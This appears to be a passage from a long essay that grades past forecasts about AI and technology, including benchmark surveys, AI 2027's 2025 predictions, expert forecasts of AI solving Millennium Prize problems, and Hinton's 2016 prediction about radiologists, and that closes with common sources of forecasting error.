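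| FrontierMath: very hard mathematics problems | 2% | 40% | 40.7% |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI | $4.7 billion | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who name computers or technology as the country's most important problem | About 0.4% | 2% | 0.625% |

The benchmark forecasts were mostly good, but two of the five were much too low. Epoch AI named only Cybench as an exception, but it did so when the best OSWorld score stood at 66.3%. That score was later corrected to 72.6%, almost 13 points above the forecast.

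Few participants explained their Cybench forecasts, but those who did often ignored the trend in scores and said the test looked hard. Many also thought companies would hide high scores to avoid scrutiny, since a model that is good at hacking competitions may be good at real attacks.

The median FrontierMath forecast was accurate partly by luck. While the survey was open, OpenAI announced o3, which raised the best score from 2% to about 24%. The median forecast before the announcement was about 30% below the eventual result, and the median after it was about 10% above. For SWE-bench, participants expected scores to keep climbing to about 90%, as often happens once scores start rising steeply, but the climb slowed near 80%.

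Participants could also give a range that they thought had an 80% chance of containing the answer. The range contained the answer about 86% of the time for three benchmarks, 70% for Cybench and 58% for revenue, so participants were most overconfident where they made their worst errors.

The revenue forecast was about half the actual figure of $30.4 billion, even though it looked only a year ahead. Its starting value was out of date because it used OpenAI's revenue for August 2024. The true total at the end of that year was about $6.4 billion. Many participants who gave reasons expected revenue to double or triple, but it grew almost fivefold, and even tripling the correct total gives only $19.2 billion. The participants were among the people most confident in AI, yet they greatly underestimated how much companies would earn from it.

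**Dangerous capabilities.** Participants also estimated the chance that OpenAI would raise its own ratings of how dangerous its models were. Their median forecasts were 60% for cybersecurity, 65% for acting autonomously, and 30% for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. OpenAI raised all three. The average Brier score of these forecasts is 0.26, about the same as for someone who said 50% each time. Many participants had argued that models would struggle to invent new weapons. Epoch AI thought this was correct, but OpenAI's criteria also covered giving meaningful help to people with basic training. The questions were hard partly because participants had to predict a company's decision about its own products.

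These self-selected enthusiasts had three advantages over the experts and superforecasters of 2022, so their results don't show that they understood AI better. They were forecasting one year ahead instead of two or three, they had recent scores for most of the benchmarks, and by late 2024 everyone had watched language models improve for two years. Participants who expected human-level machines after 2030 scored slightly better on the benchmarks than those who expected them earlier, although the difference could easily be chance. The group's beliefs may have made its forecast of public opinion worse. It expected more than three times as many Americans to be preoccupied with technology as actually were.

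### Grading AI 2027

In April 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues at the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI takes over its own development and reaches superintelligence by the end of 2027. They included many numbers so that readers could check its accuracy. In early 2026, they checked its predictions for 2025 themselves in *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*.

For each figure, they estimated how fast reality was moving compared with the scenario. If the scenario had a quantity doubling in six months and it actually took twelve, the pace would be 50%. They put the overall pace at about 65%, averaging by category so that computing power, the subject of seven of the 15 predictions, would not dominate the result. A plain average of all 15 gives 75%. One reader who had assessed the scenario independently in November 2025 said the pace seemed more like 75% to 80%.

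AI 2027's clearest miss was on SWE-bench Verified. It forecast that the best score would rise from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best model had reached only 74.5% by then and 80.9% by the end of the year. It underestimated OpenAI's annualised revenue, which reached about $20 billion against a forecast of $18 billion. That forecast was 0.9 times the actual figure, much closer than the survey's 0.53, although AI 2027 drew on a few more months of information.

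AI 2027's best-known measure is the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person would need, that a model can complete at a given success rate. At 80% success on coding tasks, progress was 1.04 times as fast as the AI Futures Project's model implied. But the project's published graph contained an error and showed faster growth, and progress was only 0.66 times as fast as that graph implied. Readers saw the graph, so 0.66 is the fairer score for the public prediction.

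A typical trajectory that matches the scenario would have 80% time horizons of about three working weeks, or 120 hours, by the end of 2026. METR, the organisation that measures time horizons, reported in November 2026 that public models had reached up to 27 hours at 50% success on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate, public models would need almost eight more months to reach 120 hours, even at the easier 50% standard. The comparison is loose because the tasks have changed and companies have stronger unreleased models.

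Most of the scenario's descriptions of 2025 held up:

- Assistants that operate a computer for their user appeared, and few people used them.
- Coding agents spread among programmers much faster than assistants did among the public.
- OpenAI and Anthropic both raised their ratings of the biological risk from their models.

The AI Futures Project admitted that some descriptions were easy to get right because they were already true when it published the scenario. Others were wrong. In the scenario, the leading company is three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but the AI Futures Project estimated the real lead in early 2026 at two months or less. AI also sped up AI research less than expected. During 2025, Kokotajlo and colleagues pushed back their expected dates for advanced AI.

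### A Millennium Prize problem by 2030

The questions with horizons closest to five years come from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, which the Forecasting Research Institute started in June 2025. Its 339 experts are computer scientists, economists, AI industry workers and policy researchers (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*). Superforecasters and a sample of the public answer the same questions.

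In August and September 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and superforecasters for the chance that AI would "solve or substantially assist in solving" a Millennium Prize problem, one of seven famous mathematical problems for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million each in 2000. Mathematicians had solved only one of them. *Wave 2* (2025) reports that the median expert gave a 10% chance by 2027, 20% by 2030 and 60% by 2040. Superforecasters gave almost the same answer for 2030. The experts disagreed widely about 2030, with a quarter giving 50% or more and another quarter 10% or less.

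AI solved two of the problems within about 14 months of the survey. On 8 September 2026, OpenAI announced a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, about whether the standard equations of fluid flow can break down. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) describes how up to 10,000 AI agents found it. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, about the distribution of prime numbers, which he had found with the model Claude. The proof runs to 17 million lines in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that other mathematicians confirmed the proof the next day with several independent checking programs.

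Nevertheless, the panel's question has not yet resolved. It depends on the Clay Mathematics Institute accepting the solution, which must first be published in a qualifying outlet, wait at least two years and gain general acceptance among mathematicians. In its *Millennium Prize Problems Update* of 4 December 2026, the institute wrote that it valued the "unhurried nature" of its evaluation and expected the path to human understanding of the Riemann proof to be arduous. Alpöge has not yet written the proof in a form that people can read. If a qualifying paper appears in 2027, the institute could accept it in 2029. But the gap was seven years for the Poincaré conjecture, the only Millennium problem solved earlier, and a similar gap here would delay acceptance past 2030.

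The question for 2027 will therefore almost certainly resolve as "no", even though in 2026 AI did what the question describes. In that case, the experts' 10% forecast will score 0.01. Their 20% forecast for 2030 will score 0.64 if that question resolves as "yes" and 0.04 if it resolves as "no".

The experts' 20% isn't a pure capability forecast either, because many of the lower forecasts took the waiting rule into account. An expert who saw a 40% chance that AI would find a proof by 2028, and a 50% chance that the institute would then accept it by 2030, would answer 20%. The forecasts for 2040 are a better guide to what the experts expected of AI, since a wait of a few years matters much less over that period. The median expert still saw a 40% chance that AI would not help to solve any of the problems in time, and a quarter put that chance at 70% or more.

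Experts with low forecasts pointed out that olympiad problems take gifted teenagers an afternoon and can be solved with known techniques, whereas a Millennium problem can take a whole career. Some thought that language models could only recombine existing ideas and that solving such a problem would need a new kind of AI. Others noted that people had solved one of the seven Millennium problems in 25 years. Experts with high forecasts replied that mathematics suits AI because a computer can check the answer, and that better language models combined with tools such as Lean would be enough. Systems like that produced both proofs, and both have Lean versions. As for new ideas, Alpöge wrote that he guided the work to the right starting point but that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line".

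Experts also disagreed about whether to believe a company's claim. In January 2025, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, predicted that his company and a group of mathematicians would solve one of the problems, which turned out to be Navier–Stokes, within 12 to 18 months. Experts with low forecasts mostly ignored or dismissed the statement, and one quoted the Clay Mathematics Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was "very far away" from contributing anything serious. A solution existed fifteen months after the president's remark. That was about two months later than Hassabis had predicted, well within the 30% margin that Mullins used, but another company solved the problem first, so his prediction about his own company's work has not come true.

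Superforecaster Dan Mayland gave that statement a lot of weight. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, he explains how he arrived at 2% for 2027, 40% for 2030 and 80% for 2040. He put 2027 near zero as soon as he read the two-year rule. For 2030, he considered that his sense of difficulty might mislead him, because AI can be good at things people find hard and poor at things they find easy. He concluded that he was more likely underestimating progress than overestimating it.

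On the website Metaculus, 17 forecasters expected a solution even later, with a median date of December 2035, according to *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024). Their question was stricter because it required AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. AI did not work independently on Alpöge's proof, and no peer-reviewed journal has published OpenAI's yet.

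OpenAI's researchers set their model to work on all six open Millennium Prize problems on 1 September 2026, a week before the company announced that it had solved one of them, the Navier-Stokes problem. One of the researchers, Noam Brown, said "We didn't expect it to solve any", as quoted in The Pioneer's *OpenAI says its AI has solved the Navier-Stokes Millennium Prize problem* (2026).

The panel was also too cautious about benchmarks. In mid-2025 its median expert expected AI to solve 75% of FrontierMath by 2030, up from 19% at the time, and the median member of the public expected 50%. By the end of 2025 the best score was 40.7%, so almost two-fifths of the rise that experts expected by 2030 had happened in about six months. For the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a test of competitive programming, the experts' median was 14% for 2026 and 33% for 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute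 acknowledges in *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* that these coding forecasts substantially underestimated progress. In spring 2026 the panel raised its expectations of AI's effect on society, according to the institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*.

### What Brooks expected of deep learning

Brooks's January 2018 predictions covered AI as well as cars. The leading method then was deep learning, which trains artificial neural networks with many layers. He expected its limits to become obvious and a successor to arrive within a decade.

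| Prediction of January 2018 | Date | Brooks's verdict | A stricter or looser reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| The popular press has stories that the era of deep learning is over | By 2020 | | True of the press, but deep learning was not over |
| A generally agreed "next big thing" in AI beyond deep learning emerges | 2023 to 2027 | Right | Not yet, because language models use deep learning |
| Press and researchers stop treating the Turing test as a valid measure of AI | No earlier than 2022 | Right | Right |
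| A conversational agent keeps long-term context and doesn't fall into repeated patterns | Laboratory version no earlier than 2023, public version in 2025 | Too optimistic | Arguably right |

Brooks's best-known success is his prediction that the "next big thing" would be something researchers were already working on and had published papers about. Large language models became the next big thing in 2023, and the key paper, *Attention Is All You Need*, was published in June 2017. He was right about the timing and about how long research takes to reach the public.

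But Brooks had predicted something beyond deep learning, and language models are a form of deep learning. In his January 2026 review, he himself describes them as built on the same kind of network with many more layers. On a strict reading, the prediction has not come true so far, though it remains open until the end of 2027. A forecaster who took it literally in 2018 would have expected developers to move away from deep learning, but the largest gains came from extending it.

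Brooks admits that he had "no idea it would be LLMs", and that in January 2023, weeks after ChatGPT appeared, he still thought the next big thing might be neuro-symbolic AI, which combines neural networks with explicit rules. He describes his predictions as being about how fast research ideas, hype, products and economic change move. That is a fair description of what he got right, so his record is little evidence that he could foresee what the technology would be able to do.

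The conversational agent is the only AI prediction in the table that Brooks marks as a failure. He accepts that ChatGPT meets half of it, since it can hold a spoken conversation without falling into recognisable patterns. He says it lacks the other half, long-term context, because its only memory that updates is the text of the conversation so far. But OpenAI added a memory feature to ChatGPT in 2024 and in April 2025 let it draw on all of a user's past conversations. The feature stores and retrieves text, which is the kind of extra mechanism Brooks says such systems would need. A lenient scorer would therefore say the prediction came true on time. It did not by Brooks's standard, which requires an agent that understands the flow of a person's life. As with robotaxis, he chose the stricter definition, though here it counts against his own forecast.

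He underestimated language models but was too optimistic about physical robots. In January 2026 he said he had expected more progress on robots by then, such as one that could carry a parcel from a van into a house, which nobody had demonstrated.

### Why so many forecasts were too low

Some forecasters did not use an available trend, as with Cybench, but extrapolation would not have fixed every error. In 2021, MATH had no past scores to extrapolate. Participants who extrapolated past growth in AI revenue greatly underestimated later growth, and progress on SWE-bench slowed down. Trend extrapolation works best for a quantity with several years of consistent data and plenty of room to rise.

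A forecaster can also use the right trend but assume that it will slow. Ajeya Cotra, then a researcher at Open Philanthropy, did this in her 2020 model of when AI would transform the economy. The model has three steps:

1. Estimate how much computation it would take to train such a system with the methods of 2020. Cotra used biological comparisons, from the computation a human brain performs between birth and adulthood up to all the computation in the evolution of animals.
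2. Reduce that requirement each year, because better algorithms achieve the same result with less computation.
3. Estimate how much computation the richest developer could afford each year, given falling hardware prices and rising budgets. The predicted year is the one in which the affordable amount first exceeds the requirement.

Cotra's median was about 2050. For the second step, she knew of a study by OpenAI researchers Danny Hernandez and Tom Brown, which found that the computation needed to match a given result in image recognition had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower halving time of two to three years, partly because researchers had worked unusually hard on the study's image benchmark. In 2024 Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* that the computation a language model needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every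 eight months.

If the computing requirement halves every two and a half years, as Cotra assumed, it falls to a quarter in five years. If it halves every eight months, it falls by a factor of about 180 in the same period, and Cotra's estimate of it would be about 45 times too high. A developer that tripled its computing power every year would need about three and a half years to make up that difference, so this one assumption can move the predicted date by several years.

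The 2050 forecast could still be right. Ho and colleagues measured progress on language, and transforming the economy may need abilities that improve more slowly. The starting requirement is also a guess that spans many orders of magnitude, so an error there could outweigh the error in forecasting algorithmic progress, in either direction. In 2022, Cotra moved her median earlier, to about 2040. She came third of the 421 participants in AI Digest's survey for 2025.

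## Did AI replace radiologists within five years?

Most forecasts of benchmark scores were too low, but one of the best-known predictions about AI and jobs overestimated AI's effect. Geoffrey Hinton, who later shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, made the prediction in 2016 about radiologists, the doctors who interpret medical images such as X-rays and CT scans. According to the podcast Data Skeptic, he made it at the Machine Learning and the Market for Intelligence conference.

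The teaching page *Is the Singularity Near* has the fullest wording of Hinton's prediction. He compared radiologists to the cartoon coyote who has run off a cliff but hasn't looked down, and said "People should stop training radiologists now." He called it "completely obvious" that deep learning would outperform radiologists within five years, because it would get much more experience. He added, "It might be ten years but we've got plenty of radiologists already."

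The economist Joshua Gans, who was there, notes that Hinton's prediction was within his expertise but his advice was not. Hinton's remark also implies that radiologists would soon have too little work.

| Part of the statement | By late 2021 | By late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability claim: AI reads scans better than radiologists | Only on narrow tests | Better than most radiologists on some scans, unproven on many others |
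| Implied consequence claim: there is too little work for radiologists | Wrong | Wrong |
| Advice: stop training radiologists | Bad advice | Bad advice |

The advice made sense only if both claims were true and the timing was right. American medical graduates need another five years to become radiologists, plus one or two for a subspecialty, according to a resident writing in The New Republic. Someone who graduated in 2017 would therefore have finished between 2022 and 2024, just after Hinton's first deadline.

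### How well AI read scans by 2021

AI had beaten radiologists on some tests by then. Mousa's *AI isn't replacing radiologists* cites CheXNet, a 2017 model that detected pneumonia on chest X-rays more accurately than a panel of radiologists. But most models looked for one condition in one type of image, while a radiologist has to notice anything that is wrong. Wachter's *Premature Autopsy* describes a demonstration of software that found a break in one forearm bone but missed a break an inch away in the other, because its developers had not trained it on that bone.

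Models also did worse at hospitals that had not supplied their training data, where equipment and record-keeping differ. Mousa reports drops of up to 20 percentage points. Developers usually train models on clear images with an unambiguous diagnosis, which are also the cases doctors find easiest.

Hinton could have learned from an earlier example. In 1998 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved software that marked suspicious areas on mammograms, after trials in which it helped radiologists find more cancers. A later study of 430,000 mammograms from 43 clinics found that doctors at the seven clinics that adopted such software carried out 20% more biopsies but did not find more cancers.

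### How well AI read scans by 2026

The strongest evidence in AI's favour comes from breast screening. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned 105,934 women to screening with or without AI. Without AI, two radiologists read each mammogram. With AI, the software decided whether one or two radiologists should read it and marked suspicious areas. Screening with AI caught 80.5% of cancers, compared with 73.8% without it, and both methods correctly cleared 98.5% of healthy women. Earlier results from the trial showed that AI cut radiologists' reading work by 44%, according to ICT Health's *AI-supported mammography leads to fewer aggressive breast cancers* (2026).

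The trial began in April 2021, so software that could take over some of the reading existed within Hinton's five years. But a radiologist still read every scan, so the trial compared radiologists with and without AI and did not test AI alone. *AI Replaces Second Mammogram Readers in UK Trial* (Yesil, 2026) reports that a British trial of 700,000 women is now testing whether software can replace one of the two readers of each mammogram.

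The most direct comparison between AI and radiologists is for CT scans of the abdomen, which show many organs across hundreds of images. Researchers at the Chinese company Alibaba and a university hospital trained a model called *RADAR* on more than 400,000 scans and doctors' reports on them. It looks for 146 conditions at once. In a test on 300 patients, it did better on average than 23 of 26 radiologists and slightly worse than the other three, all senior, according to 澎湃新闻's *首个专家级通用医疗影像AI登上《科学》* (2026).

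RADAR also performed nearly as well at other hospitals. 新智元's *Hinton错了！中国AI登顶Science，全球首个专家级通用影像AI来了* (2026) reports that RADAR's average AUC, the chance that a model scores a random patient with a condition above a random patient without it, was 0.913 at first and about 0.895 at eight outside hospitals. However, radiologists normally also know a patient's symptoms and history, which can change what an image means.

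Other models' results still vary from place to place. *What a Large Prostate MRI Study Reveals About AI* (Hall, 2026) describes a model that was about as accurate as radiologists overall. In one screening group it found 26% more high-grade cancers but more than doubled unnecessary biopsies. In another it found about as many significant cancers as radiologists did, with 19% fewer unnecessary biopsies.

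General-purpose chatbots have improved quickly on difficult cases. In *Radiology's Last Exam (RadLE)* (2025), radiologists diagnosed 83% of 50 hard cases correctly and the best model 30%. In a 2026 version with 200 cases, the best model was nearly as accurate as radiologists. But the main score deducts points for confident errors, and radiologists scored 988.7 to the best model's 758, according to The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong*.

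By late 2026, Hinton's capability claim was therefore right for some kinds of scan, if "radiologists" means most radiologists rather than the best ones, but not yet for radiology as a whole. Mitchell Katz, who runs New York City's public hospitals, is more confident, saying that AI could replace "a great deal of radiologists" now. AuntMinnie's *Replacing radiologists doesn't remove risk* quotes him and disagrees. Both sides have an interest, since Katz would save money by replacing radiologists and a company that sells imaging software wrote the reply.

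### What happened to radiologists' jobs

The number of active radiologists in the United States grew by about 10% in ten years, according to an economist quoted in *A decade after the 'Godfather of AI' said radiologists were obsolete* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026). *Your A.I. Radiologist Will Not Be With You Soon* (Lohr, 2025) reports that the radiology staff at the Mayo Clinic, a large American hospital group, had grown by 55% since Hinton's prediction, to more than 400. Mayo is not typical, but it is a useful case because it uses AI heavily, with more than 250 models across the clinic.

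Headcounts change slowly in a profession with such long training, so vacancies and pay are better early signs of falling demand. Both point to a shortage:

- **Vacancies:** In May 2026 there were 7,469 open job advertisements for radiologists, of which 1,470 had been open for more than 60 days.
- **Pay:** Average pay reached $571,000 in 2025, up 9% in a year. Mousa's slightly lower figure of $520,000 was already 48% above the 2015 level, while US prices rose by about a third.
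- **Training places:** American programmes offered a record 1,208 places in 2025, 4% more than the year before.

The American College of Radiology, the profession's own association, expects the number of radiologists to grow 26% over 30 years, according to Radiology Business' *NY Times revisits Nobel Prize winner’s prediction AI will render radiologists obsolete*. This is another long-range forecast, so it is much weaker evidence than the vacancies and pay.

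### Why better image reading did not mean fewer radiologists

Reading scans is only part of a radiologist's job, which also includes choosing and supervising scans, advising other doctors, talking to patients and teaching. A 2012 study at three hospitals found that radiologists spent only 36% of their time interpreting images. In the RADAR test, AI help cut reading time by 30.7%, which would save about 11% of a radiologist's time if reading takes up 36% of the day. As a reader of Mousa's article pointed out, the saving would be larger for the many radiologists who now work remotely and do little but read. If reading takes up 90% of their day, they would save about 28%.

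Curtis Langlotz, a radiologist at Stanford, says in Imaging Technology News' *Can AI Solve Radiology’s Efficiency Crisis?* (2026) that AI tools that flag possible problems can slow radiologists down because they have to check every flag.

**Liability and payment rules favour a human reader.** Medicare and Medicaid, the main US public health insurance programmes, pay for a scan's interpretation only if a licensed physician does the final read. Many malpractice insurers refuse to cover diagnoses that software makes alone, since one fault could harm thousands of patients. The FDA also has stricter requirements for software that works without a doctor. Some products meet them, such as IDx-DR, which checks photographs of the eye for damage from diabetes. Its maker accepts liability if clinics use it as directed, but the approval covers only adults with good-quality images and no earlier diagnosis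 of such damage.

**Each hospital has to check that a model works on its own patients.** The prostate results show that the same software can reduce biopsies in one place and double them in another. Developers often leave this work to the buyer. Of the models in 2024 whose developers reported the number of test sites, 38% were tested on data from only one hospital. Wachter adds that hospitals usually buy a separate product for each condition, and each can cost tens of thousands of dollars a year.

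**Doctors order more scans when scans become cheaper and faster.** When hospitals replaced film with digital images in the early 2000s, one Vancouver hospital's radiologists became 27% more productive at reading X-rays and 98% more productive at reading CT scans within a year. No radiologists lost their jobs. Between 2000 and 2008, the number of scans per insured American rose 60%.

If AI cuts the time radiologists spend on each scan, including related work, by 11%, a 12% rise in the number of scans cancels the saving. US caseloads rose by 25% between 2018 and early 2025, which would have more than used up the time saved. AI caused only part of that increase, since the population was also ageing and more people had insurance.

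These obstacles explain why automating a task, even an important one, is different from replacing the people who do it. They don't guarantee that radiologists' jobs are safe, because governments can change payment rules and AI may take on other parts of the work.

### Did Hinton mean only the reading of images?

Hinton has revised his account several times. In 2023 he said deep learning would need another 10 or 15 years to match radiologists, according to The New Republic. In 2025 he told Lohr that he had spoken too broadly, had meant only image analysis, and had been wrong about the timing but not the direction. Two months later he said he had expected AI to interpret most images within about five years "with radiologists just checking up on them", and had been wrong "by about a factor of three", according to the transcript in Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025). That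 would put the date at about 2031.

Hinton's 2016 wording partly supports the reading that he meant only image analysis. His reason, that deep learning would get more experience, applies to reading images and not to talking to patients. But he didn't mention radiologists continuing to check the AI's work, which would still require training them. His advice to stop training radiologists, his comparison of them to a coyote already over the edge of a cliff, and his remark about having "plenty of radiologists already" were all about the profession as a whole.

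Hinton gave a better explanation in June 2026, in Big Technology's *He Predicted AI Would Wipe Out Radiologists*. His idea of a radiologist came from a former student who disliked dealing with people and spent his working day interpreting scans, so he had treated that task as the whole job. He also said he had overlooked that cheaper scans lead to more scans, and called his forecast "a bad prediction". Asked whether there would eventually be fewer radiologists, he said he didn't know.

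In the same interview he said he hadn't thought of it as a public statement, because "It was just a lecture at a hospital." He had said something similar at a hospital, but the famous version came from the conference. *AI versus MD* (Mukherjee, 2017) also quotes him repeating it to a journalist from *The New Yorker*.

"Wrong on timing but not direction" is a fair description of the prediction about what AI would be able to do. It doesn't fit the prediction that AI would replace radiologists, because their employment, pay and vacancies have all risen. Wachter still expects the country to eventually need fewer radiologists, though over several decades.

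In 2025 Hinton also told Lohr that within a few years AI and radiologists would read most images together. By June 2026 he expected AI to eventually read nearly all of them, with radiologists perhaps advising on a few tricky cases. Computer assistance can also lead doctors to miss cancers. In a 2004 experiment that Mousa describes, breast specialists who saw a computer's prompts found barely half of the cancers, while others who read the same films without prompts found 68%. Many who saw the prompts seemed to take the absence of one as a sign that nothing was wrong. The Swedish trial had the opposite result, so the outcome depends on both the software and how doctors use it.

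### Did the prediction turn students away?

There is some evidence that predictions about AI discouraged medical students from choosing radiology. The resident in The New Republic knew "at least a few people" who chose other careers because of such predictions. Wachter writes that graduates of US medical schools filled only 41% of radiology training places in 2020, as students decided that the career was too risky. By 2024, the number of US students choosing diagnostic radiology had nearly doubled.

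The timing fits, but it doesn't prove that Hinton was the cause. Wachter gives no figure for the years before 2016, and students also respond to pay, workload and the number of jobs. An oncologist made a similar prediction in the same year as Hinton, writing in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that machine learning would displace much of radiologists' work.

If these warnings put students off, they added to today's shortage of radiologists, because people who would have started training in 2018 to 2020 would be working by now. The shortage is still evidence against the prediction, but the prediction would be one of its causes.

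## Which mistakes recur across these predictions?

Hinton expected too much of AI too soon when he implied that radiologists would run out of work. Half of the predictions in the table below erred in the same direction. The table covers predictions from the earlier sections that were made about three to seven years ahead, have come due and can be checked. A forecaster who repeated the same error about the same market, as IDC did with headsets, counts once. The car executives' 18 overdue predictions also count once, because they all rested on one belief.

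| Kind of claim | Too high or too early | About right | Too low or too late | Depends on the definition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | 1 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Availability | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Adoption | 11 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Consequence | 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| All | 15 | 4 | 8 | 3 |

The four successes are Jupiter's forecasts of online shopping, Altman's prediction about legal and medical advice, Kokotajlo's about AI agents, and Brooks's cautious dates for driverless cars up to 2025. The table includes only two other claims from Kokotajlo's long essay, about chatbot users and propaganda. Stoll and Ballmer were both too pessimistic, but the table omits them because they set no dates.

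The sample is hand-picked, so these totals are not base rates. Adoption claims are the most common because research firms publish so many of them with numbers.

The largest overestimates, by factors of 9 to 19, were for headsets, which few people owned at the time. Most of the underestimates were for things that were already growing fast, such as online shopping in 1995 and smartphones in 2011. But Negroponte overestimated the number of internet users even though it was growing by more than half every year.

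### Counting from the demonstration

Forecasters tend to count the years to mass use from the day they see a demonstration, which shows only that a technology can do something under conditions its makers chose. *Four Time Scales for Technology Development and Deployment* (Brooks, August 2026) attributes many wrong dates to people confusing four processes that run at different speeds.

| Process | Duration, according to Brooks | One of his examples |
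|---|---|---|
| Research, from an idea to a solid laboratory demonstration | 10 to 20 years, sometimes far longer | Researchers first modelled artificial neurons in 1943, and neural networks took over image labelling in 2012 |
| Hype | Months | San Francisco's buses carried no adverts for AI agents in mid-2025, and a year later most of their AI adverts were about agents |
| Deployment at scale | 20 years or more for software, longer for hardware | Linux dates from 1991, and Microsoft adopted it in 2012 |
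| Reshaping the economy | More than 50 years of large-scale use | Electricity in homes, shipping containers |

It is especially easy to confuse the pace of research with the pace of deployment. Once a laboratory has a solid demonstration, big improvements can follow every six months or so, and forecasters assume that deployment will move as fast. Brooks heard a talk about a car driving itself on a freeway near Munich in 1987, and in 2012 he rode in a forerunner of Waymo's cars on a Californian freeway. The public could not hail such a car with nobody at the wheel until 2020.

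In *Deployment at scale takes decades*, Brooks gives an example from his own research. In 1985 he and a French team independently proposed that a robot could correct its map whenever it recognised a place it had visited before. Hundreds of researchers worked on the idea, but it took about thirty years to become practical, partly because it needed cheap graphics chips.

Much of the delay happens after the engineering is finished. The economist Shane Greenstein, in Digitopoly's *Amara’s Law* (2026), attributes it to friction inside the organisations that might use a product. An organisation adopting a new tool has to follow its purchasing rules, check compatibility, train staff and change people's habits. Designers seldom foresee what will persuade users. VideaHealth, which makes software that finds cavities on dental X-rays, found that dentists liked its coloured overlays because they could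 show them to patients reluctant to have a filling.

ChatGPT doesn't fit Brooks's durations easily, since it reached a billion weekly users in under four years. One reader of his essay suggested that the cycles were getting shorter, especially with generative AI. Brooks replied that people had made the same "this time is different" mistake in all his examples. He could argue that ChatGPT came at the end of decades of research, or that most businesses have yet to reorganise around it. But he gives no rule for when each period starts, so his durations can be made to fit almost any outcome afterwards. They are more useful for asking what a predicted date refers to. Another reader proposed separating a successful demonstration, repeatable operation on the intended task, and a rollout to other sites, because suppliers may call all three "deployment".

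### Misplacing the steep part of the curve

Even a forecaster who is right about how many people will eventually use a product can be badly wrong about year five. The usual formula for an S-curve is the logistic function:

N = K / (1 + e^(−k(t − m))).

N is the number of users in year t, K is the level at which the number stops growing, and k sets how steep the curve is. The midpoint, m, is the year when half of the eventual users have joined and growth is fastest. If K is 100 million, k is 1, and the forecaster puts the midpoint in year 5, the forecast for that year is 50 million.

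| True midpoint | Users in year 5 | The forecast of 50 million is |
|---|---|---|
| Year 3 | 88.1 million | 1.8 times too low |
| Year 5 | 50 million | Exact |
| Year 7 | 11.9 million | 4.2 times too high |

The forecaster is off by two years in both the first and last rows, but the error in users is much larger when the product is late. The geometric mean of the two forecast ratios is about 1.5, so forecasters with no bias towards early or late dates could still appear to overestimate adoption by about 50%. This may explain some of the overestimates in this record.

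Timing errors alone probably can't explain why the headset forecasts were too high. With k equal to 1, placing the midpoint two years too early makes a forecast at most 7.4 times too high. A forecast 19 times too high, like IDC's for 2020, would need an error of almost three years. But shipments were lower in 2023 than in 2021, so the steep part of the curve still had not arrived three years later. IDC more likely overestimated how many people would ever want a headset.

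Forecasters can learn very little from early sales about how many users a product will eventually have. Two products could have the same growth rate, k, but level off at 100 million users and a billion users, with the larger one reaching its midpoint in year 7.3 instead of year 5. The smaller product would have 1.80 million users in year 1 and 4.7 million in year 2, while the larger would have 1.83 million and 5.0 million. A forecaster in year 2 could not tell from user numbers which was which, but by year 10 the smaller would have 99 million users and the larger 937 million.

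Forecasters who extend a trend's early growth miss the point where it levels off. Luu found that Alvin Toffler often declared a trend important and likely to continue just as it was about to stop.

Shi and Herniman (2023), in *The role of expectation in innovation evolution*, point out that adoption curves have little or no predictive power before a product has users, so investors and managers rely on expectations instead.

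Technology itself may not improve smoothly either. M'Hamdi and Jeong (2026), in *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities*, studied about 1.74 million product records from two electronic component distributors. They looked closely at 29 performance measures, such as memory chip speed, and counted an improvement as substantial if the best products got at least about 26% better. In 78% of cases, the burst of substantial improvement lasted a single year. On average, that first year accounted for 79% of the total gain over three years.

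M'Hamdi and Jeong then tried to forecast the next jump for 204 measures. Adding data about the range of products on sale and competition between manufacturers did not improve on forecasts based on past performance alone. Electronic components are a narrow field, but chatbots similarly performed poorly for years and then suddenly improved.

### Present faults and chains of conditions

Sceptics often treat a technology's present faults as permanent. Stoll did this with payments on the early web and Ballmer with the price of the iPhone. Companies have a reason to spend money on faults that many customers complain about, so the best-known faults may be among the first to be fixed.

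Jeffrey Funk gives better advice in *What's Behind Technological Hype?* (*Issues in Science and Technology*). He recommends asking whether cost and performance are improving and how fast. But in 2019 he also cited Tesla's years of losses and high prices as reasons to doubt the optimism about electric cars, and Tesla made its first annual profit the next year. The rapid fall in battery costs, which he acknowledged, would have been a better guide.

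Enthusiasts make the reverse mistake when they treat the remaining faults as details, as the car executives did with rare traffic situations. Forecasters can't use a fault's size or the engineers' confidence to tell how long the fault will last. Some obstacles also have little to do with engineering. For example, better speech recognition doesn't make people more willing to ask private questions aloud on a train.

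Forecasts also go wrong when they depend on several conditions at once. The headset forecasts multiplied quantities, so one wrong ownership share made every later figure wrong. Probabilities multiply too. If a robotaxi service needs five things to be ready by a certain date, and each has an independent 80% chance, the chance that all five are ready is 0.8⁵, or about 33%.

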